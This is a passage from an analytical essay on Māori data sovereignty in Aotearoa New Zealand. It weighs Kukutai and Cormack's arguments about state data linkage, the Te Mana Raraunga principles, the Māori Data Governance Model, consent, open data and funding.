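Johnston answers the charge of bias by saying that the tool is accurate for Māori and that sentencing judges do not see the scores, which limits the risk of a vicious circle. Keeping the scores from judges is a real safeguard, though it does not cover parole. The accuracy claim is weaker because Corrections measures accuracy by who returns to prison, and Johnston himself notes that the police have acknowledged bias in their frontline work. In 2005 the Waitangi Tribunal found that Corrections had breached Treaty principles by failing to consult Māori adequately about the tool, but it did not find proof that the tool harmed them.

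The Department of Corrections is now considering newer technology. Its *Long-Term Insights Briefing* (2026) suggests that data analytics could help staff manage individual risks and that facial recognition could track prisoners. The briefing repeats an earlier warning that technology could worsen disparities in prisons, but does not settle how using the technology would affect Treaty obligations. In her December 2025 evidence, Kukutai does not discuss AI by name, but she argues that Māori should be able to question and influence the algorithms that affect them.

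### The Young Parent Payment

The chapter's other case, the Young Parent Payment, involves named people. The payment supports parents aged 16 to 19, and officials use shared information to check that they meet conditions such as attending budgeting and parenting courses. Parents who don't meet these conditions can lose money. Cormack and Kukutai note that most other people on benefits face far less monitoring, and that Māori women account for more than half of teenage pregnancies.

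The monitoring is still in place, with some changes. The Ministry of Social Development's *improving the flexibility of money management in the youth service* (2021) explains that compulsory money management, in force since 2012, is meant to cover a young person's essential costs while teaching financial skills. The ministry was still using it in July 2025 but planned to pay childcare assistance and a training allowance directly to the young people, according to its *Excluding Flexible Childcare Assistance and the Training Incentive Allowance* (2025). The case is good evidence of unequal surveillance but weak evidence about the IDI, where researchers cannot see names or stop anyone's payment.

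### The case for linked data

Linked data can also show that the state is treating people badly. The Otago Daily Times reported that analysts working on the crime model found offenders sentenced to community work were 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to be reconvicted within two years than those who were fined. Officials told judges that a fine could be the better option in some cases. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but nobody could have studied the question on this scale without linking court records to later outcomes. Māori could gain more than most from such findings because the courts punish them more often.

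Researchers have also used the IDI to follow premature babies into later life. The Social Investment Agency's *Wellbeing of children and young people who offend* says its IDI research shaped decisions in 2022 and 2023 to strengthen support for young people with the greatest needs.

Kukutai and Cormack accept that data can bring such benefits, but their concern is who chooses the questions. VINE summarises a study that linked about 1,000 people born in Dunedin to government records and found that a fifth of them accounted for nearly 80% of the group's "economic burden". The burdens included welfare payments, criminal convictions and "fatherless child-rearing". The researchers also found that these people tended to have grown up poor and suffered maltreatment, which is a strong argument for helping children early. But the researchers chose to describe them as a burden, and Māori researchers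 might instead have counted what the state failed to provide.

### The right "to not be known by the state"

Beyond asking for better questions, Cormack and Kukutai claim that Māori have a collective right "to not be known by the state", and not to be placed in groups that analysts construct, especially groups shaped by colonial ideas about race. One of their examples of a constructed group is the children of people in prison.

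Taken literally, the right would be hard to reconcile with public services, since hospitals need information about their patients. It would also be hard to reconcile with the chapter's own account of Māori health research. For at least four decades, Māori researchers have used data the state collected to show how its policies affect Māori health. Cormack and Kukutai call this counter-surveillance, because the people the state observes are also watching the state. The research has supplied evidence for claims against the Crown, and by June 2020 claimants were seeking to have more than 200 claims included in the Waitangi Tribunal's health inquiry.

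These researchers also reused records for a purpose that the people in them may not have known about. If lack of consent were the whole problem, the same objection would apply to their work and to Stats NZ's. Cormack and Kukutai can distinguish the two only by asking who controls the data and who benefits, so their case against the state is mainly about authority.

Kukutai's 2025 evidence fits this reading. She argues that Māori women have a right to be "made statistically visible, on our own terms", and that gaps in the figures make it harder to justify spending on their needs. She adds that only 45% of the countries with Indigenous peoples that held a census between 2005 and 2014 recognised those peoples in it. But she wants Māori to decide what to share, with whom and on what terms. She says she is not asking the Crown to collect more data on Māori women, or to break down all its datasets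 for anyone to see.

That removes the contradiction in principle but leaves a practical difficulty. Māori could refuse to let a ministry single out prisoners' children and still use hospital records to measure how the health system treats Māori patients. But comparing Māori patients with other New Zealanders works only if the records cover nearly everyone and identify Māori accurately. Each group that withdraws its data to avoid official attention therefore also weakens the evidence that the state has neglected it.

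## What would Māori control of Māori data require, and can the state provide it?

To control their data, Māori would need the authority to decide what data about them is collected, linked and published, and enough legal power and money to enforce those decisions. Kukutai and Cormack think the state could provide part of this by sharing authority over the records it already holds. They think it couldn't provide all of it, because the state can't grant authority that already belongs to Māori.

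### Sovereignty, governance and privacy

Governments often use "data sovereignty" to mean that a country's own laws apply to its data, which depends largely on where the servers are. In *Māori Data Governance Model*, Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023) use "Māori data sovereignty" more broadly, to cover who has authority over Māori data, wherever it is.

Where data is stored still matters. Under a 2018 law, Australia can require companies to hand over data they store there, even if it is encrypted, according to The Spinoff's *Whose data is it anyway?* (2020). Keeping data in New Zealand may not solve the problem, because it is unclear whose law applies if an American company owns the building. Te Tumu Paeroa, which administers Māori land for its owners, has taken space in Microsoft's New Zealand data centres. West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*,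 treats this as a possible step towards local storage but doubts it amounts to sovereignty while a foreign company controls the infrastructure.

New Zealand's Privacy Act protects individuals but not groups. In "Pushing the space", their chapter in Walter, Kukutai and colleagues' *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Policy*, Kukutai and Cormack argue that a group has collective privacy beyond that of its members. They found few laws anywhere that protect it. The main exception they found is Canada, where some First Nations have passed their own privacy laws.

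A ministry could meet the usual standards for sovereignty and privacy by keeping Māori health records on a server in Wellington, under New Zealand law and with every name removed. But this arrangement would fall short of Māori data sovereignty if Māori had no say over the records.

Māori data governance consists of the rules, structures and legal instruments through which Māori exercise control over Māori data. Kukutai told the Waitangi Tribunal that only Māori can exercise Māori data sovereignty. A ministry cannot exercise it on their behalf, but it can take part in governance by following rules that Māori help to set.

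### Applying the principles to one project

Te Mana Raraunga grouped its 16 principles under six Māori values, which Kukutai and Cormack reprint with English equivalents.

| Value | English equivalent | What the principles cover |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga | Authority | Control of data, where to store it, and data that supports self-government |
| Whakapapa (literally genealogy) | Relationships | Where data came from, categories that suit Māori needs, and protection from future harm |
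| Whanaungatanga | Obligations | Balancing individual and group rights, and accountability to the people the data comes from |
| Kotahitanga | Collective benefit | Benefits for Māori, a Māori data workforce, and ties with other Indigenous peoples |
| Manaakitanga | Reciprocity | Respect and consent |
| Kaitiakitanga | Guardianship | Care of data, Māori ethics, and limits on access |

Suppose a ministry wants to link school, housing and hospital records to find out whether Māori children in damp rented houses miss more school. The study could do a lot of good. Under the Five Safes framework, Stats NZ would mainly check the researchers, the security and the public benefit.

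Principle 1.1, on control, would involve Māori much earlier. It gives them a right to control every stage from creating data to reusing it, so they would decide whether to link the records at all. They could also change the question, for example to how quickly landlords make repairs.

Principle 5.2 requires free, prior and informed consent for the collection and use of all data from or about Māori. This is a collective right that lets an Indigenous people agree to or refuse a project that affects it before the project starts. In this case, parents gave the hospital information so that it could treat their children, and neither they nor their iwi agreed to the research. But the principle lets stronger governance make up for weaker consent, so a Māori body with the power to reject the study might approve it without the ministry contacting every family.

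The hardest principle to apply is 3.1, on balancing rights. Under it, individual rights have to be balanced with those of the group, and "in some contexts" the group's rights prevail. The principle does not specify those contexts or who identifies them. A mother might want her family left out of a study that her iwi supports, or she might welcome the study while her iwi fears that newspapers will call its children truants.

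Under principle 6.3, Māori would decide which data to restrict (*tapu*) and which to open (*noa*). For example, they might publish the national result but share an iwi's figures only with that iwi.

The ministry could still do the study, probably with changes, but it would no longer have the final say. Kukutai and colleagues stress that non-Māori could keep using Māori data, under clearer conditions.

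### Why they think the state can provide only part of it

Stats NZ has made a more limited change. In 2019 it piloted Ngā Tikanga Paihere, a framework that adds ten Māori concepts to the five safes. As Sporle, Hudson and West explain in Walter and colleagues' book, each application to use Māori data in the IDI gets a score based on factors such as the researchers' ties to the communities concerned and the possible harm to those communities. A committee uses the score to help decide whether to approve the application, decline it or ask for more information.

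This could stop a badly prepared team from doing the housing study, but not Stats NZ from linking the records, because that decision comes earlier. Around the time Stats NZ committed to the trial, it was also filling gaps in the 2018 census with government records, and Māori had no input into that decision. Kukutai and Cormack conclude that Māori may help decide who uses linked data but appear to have no influence over whether the state links it.

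They call this "containment", meaning that the state accepts some Māori authority but keeps it within limits the state sets. Their older example is kōhanga reo, the Māori-language preschools that Māori mothers and grandmothers started and paid for in the early 1980s. The state later brought them under its own funding and rules, and enrolments fell from the mid-1990s. The example is less clear than they suggest. There were more than 800 of these preschools in 1994, some years after the state stepped in, and the Waitangi Tribunal report they quote blames too little government support, which is a complaint about neglect more than control.

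Kukutai and Cormack also warn of what the scholar Sara Ahmed calls "non-performativity", where an institution's public commitment to equity or anti-racism takes the place of action. Their example is the Ministry of Health's Māori health strategy, which they consider excellent. Māori experts had significant input into it, yet poor care and institutional racism remained as much of a problem as before.

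They argue from this record that full Indigenous data sovereignty "cannot be realized within the architecture of the colonial settler state", because the state regards itself as the only source of sovereignty. This is partly true by definition. If sovereignty means authority that does not depend on the state's permission, no state can grant it. Their more testable claim is that the state will offer only weak forms of governance, such as voluntary principles, and then treat the matter as settled.

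Kukutai and Cormack weigh two approaches to self-determination. Murphy proposes a "relational" form, in which Indigenous peoples govern some matters themselves and share decisions on others, because their lives and institutions are closely tied to everyone else's. Coulthard, writing about First Nations in Canada, thinks that seeking recognition from the state risks reproducing colonial power, and urges Indigenous peoples to build their own practices of freedom. Moana Jackson also rejects the idea that Māori can exercise self-determination within the systems that colonisation favoured.

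Kukutai and Cormack share Coulthard and Jackson's goal but won't abandon state systems. Hospitals and schools will keep records about Māori whether or not Māori advocates take part. If the advocates left, officials would go on linking those records with fewer people to object. Working with officials has had some results. Sporle, Hudson and West report that Te Mana Raraunga's direct contact with the Government Statistician helped win a temporary halt on new approvals for researchers to use the IDI from overseas.

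Coulthard's objection still has force, and Kukutai and Cormack themselves see a risk of Māori "being co-opted into our own surveillance". In response, they propose seeking strong governance of the state's data, backed by legislation, while iwi and hapū build separate systems.

### The Māori Data Governance Model

The 2023 Model is their most detailed plan for the government's role in Māori control of Māori data. They wrote it with co-authors for Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of an iwi leaders' group that has had a formal agreement with Stats NZ since 2019. It builds on 2020 meetings between Māori representatives and senior officials from 16 agencies. Its goal is "data for self-determination", so that iwi, hapū and other Māori groups can pursue aims they set themselves.

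The Model has eight parts, or *pou* (pillars), which Kukutai summarised for the Tribunal:

- **Workforce:** invest in Māori data skills and leadership, and adopt anti-racist practices.
- **Infrastructure:** build systems that suit Māori purposes, including storage spread over many places.
- **Collection:** collect data for a clear purpose that reflects Māori needs, with free, prior and informed consent as a minimum.
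- **Protection:** combine privacy and security with Māori authority.
- **Access, sharing and repatriation:** set rules for sharing data, return Māori data to Māori, and share the benefits fairly.
- **Use and reuse:** obtain individual and collective consent, and put Māori research questions first.
- **Quality:** apply standards that Māori define, and hold agencies to them.
- **Classification:** settle what counts as Māori data and which kinds need special protection.

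The rules on use also let Māori challenge colonial assumptions in the design of algorithms. The Model covers technology that agencies buy from private companies, such as facial recognition. Te Kāhui Raraunga has since added an AI framework, calling for an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*.

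Kukutai and colleagues recognise that this could become one more set of voluntary guidelines. They report that Māori at the meetings did not want more advisory committees, and many wanted a Chief Māori Data Steward with the same standing as the government's chief data steward. Other options include audits, a public register of breaches, a ban on sending some data overseas, and a new law on Māori data rights.

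They also suggest an independent statutory body, and name the Māori Health Authority as an existing example. Parliament abolished that authority in 2024. A data body with legal powers would be stronger than voluntary guidelines, but a later government could remove it in the same way.

### Who uses the Model

Uptake has been patchy. Kukutai told the Tribunal in December 2025 that the Crown had been reluctant to put Māori data sovereignty into practice, probably because doing so would challenge its power over the data. Her examples of use come mostly from researchers and from outside central government. She and other Māori women researchers turned the Model into a checklist for health data. Payments NZ, which governs the country's core payment systems, adapted the Model and set out the eight parts in *Māori Data Governance Pou* (2024). Within government, the foreign ministry (MFAT) published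 its *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024), with a governance group and a roadmap.

West likewise found in November 2025 that use of the Model and similar frameworks was voluntary and depended on the organisations that already control the data. Some said they wanted to follow the principles but had no concrete plan or money to do so. West also describes an audit in which the government's Covid-19 contact-tracing app met seven of 24 criteria drawn from the Model, partly met eight and failed nine. These assessments are not fully independent, since Kukutai co-wrote the audit and works in the research programme for which West did the review. But Kukutai and West have little reason to understate the Model's success.

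The principles have spread further in research. West notes that the Health Research Council, the main funder of health research, has built them into its policies. *Poipoia Te Kākano Kia Puāwai* (King, Paki Paki and colleagues, including Cormack, 2026) reviewed texts that applied Māori concepts to data sovereignty or governance. The search returned 2,413 records, and 32 texts were included. That proportion doesn't measure uptake, because a broad search always turns up irrelevant material. The review identified 21 concepts, and the six most frequent were the six values of Te Mana Raraunga, which suggests how far the network has shaped the field.

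Iwi have meanwhile built their own systems. They ran a pilot to collect data for the 2023 census, and Kukutai cites an RNZ report of Māori participation as high as 92% in the pilot areas. Te Kāhui Raraunga also runs Te Whata, a platform where iwi can see figures about their people and add data that nobody else can open. During the pandemic, iwi used its vaccination figures to decide which neighbourhoods to visit. A storage network called Te Pā Tūwatawata is meant to store data at *marae*, the communal centres of Māori kin groups.

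These projects show that iwi can collect and use data well, but not yet that they can do without the state, because most of the data in Te Whata comes from government agencies, including the census.

### Who decides when Māori disagree

Kukutai's own hapū, Ngāti Tiipa, has a partial answer. Its researchers explain in *The Māori Data Privacy Framework* (Clark, Kukutai and colleagues, 2025) that information about ancestors, genealogy and land belongs to the collective, while individuals have authority over their contact details and health records. To oversee the collective rights, a meeting of the hapū decided in 2024 to revive its *rūnanga*, or council, which first met in 1862. Descendants can register to see family material on the hapū's website. Some of the genealogy reveals painful family histories, and the researchers are still working out how to limit parts of it to direct descendants.

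The line between personal and collective data is not always clear. For *If It Don't Talk, It's Not Whakapapa Data*, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai (2026) held two meetings with 23 members of Ngāti Tiipa, with the consent of both the marae committee and each participant. The group discussed a supermarket's trial of facial recognition, which could capture images of *moko kauae*, the chin tattoos of Māori women. A woman who wears one said that it "really belongs to whānau". The participants also found that old coroner's records revealed family ties only to people who already knew the family. Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai conclude that whether something is genealogical data depends on its context. This makes the classification system that the Model calls for harder to create, since an official who labels a file may not know what it would reveal to a relative.

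A hapū can settle such matters at a meeting, but a national database holds records about people from every iwi, and about Māori who don't know their iwi or don't want it to speak for them. Kukutai and Cormack write that, from a hapū or iwi perspective, the true population is everyone descended from the founding ancestor, whether or not they know or claim the connection. That definition works well for genealogy, but it is a weaker basis for letting a tribal authority decide what happens to the hospital records of someone who has never dealt with that authority.

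The national bodies don't fully solve this problem either. The iwi leaders' data group consists of tribal chairs and their advisers, while a voluntary executive runs Te Mana Raraunga, which anyone can join. Māori voters as a whole don't elect either body. King and colleagues found less in the literature on the priorities of young Māori, disabled Māori and *takatāpui* (Māori of diverse sexualities and genders), who could be outvoted within their own communities.

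Kukutai and Cormack could reply that a ministry now makes these decisions without asking any of these people. That is a good reason to change who decides, but it doesn't settle how much power a collective should have over a member who objects. Ngāti Tiipa's rule for health records, which leaves authority with the individual, would be a sensible default for the state's data too. A collective decision would also be required when researchers want to publish results about a group.

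### Consent to records that never stop

Kukutai told the Tribunal that free, prior and informed consent is "almost impossible to uphold" when dealings with government agencies continuously generate data. She was criticising the replacement of the census with administrative records. But hospitals and schools generate records with or without a census, so the difficulty also affects the Model, which makes such consent the minimum requirement for collecting data.

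The consent problem is more manageable if agencies treat collection and reuse separately. A nurse can't wait for an iwi to approve a blood test, but a ministry can ask before it links the result to school records, and there are far fewer new linkages than blood tests. A Māori governance body could consider each new linkage, as principle 5.2 allows. Strictly speaking, this would be oversight and not consent, because a person who objected could still be included in the dataset. It would work only if people accepted that the body could speak for them, so it still depends on solving the problem of representation.

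### Open data

New Zealand has also promised to make government data freely available for reuse. Sporle, Hudson and West acknowledge that Māori data sovereignty is "at odds with the open data intent" of many well-funded government policies. Open data serves democracy by letting people outside government check what officials do. If Māori bodies could restrict data, they could also prevent outsiders from examining how well those bodies perform.

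Indigenous advocates have tried to reconcile the two. Many researchers follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which Kukutai helped to found, added the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. West says CARE is meant to complement FAIR. For most data it probably can, because national totals on Māori health can be open without exposing any community. But authority to control includes the authority to refuse, so when a community wants to withhold data that researchers want to publish, the principles conflict and one set must take priority. Digital labels offer a compromise by showing where data came from and how a community wants people to use it, but they are not legally enforceable.

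### Who pays

Kukutai told the Tribunal there were "no valid reasons" for the Crown not to put the Model into effect, but she also said it would need considerable money for infrastructure and staff. Cost is a valid reason for a government to move slowly, though not a good reason to do nothing. In 2020 Canada allocated CA$73 million for a national First Nations data strategy, which shows that a government can pay for such work.

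State money also creates a dependence Kukutai and Cormack want to escape, as their account of the preschools shows. Few iwi can afford to build the systems alone, but long-term funding that ministers can't easily withdraw could reduce the risk. Kukutai suggested putting some of the savings from ending the traditional census into data collection run by Māori communities. That reform is on hold, so the government may not have those savings to share.
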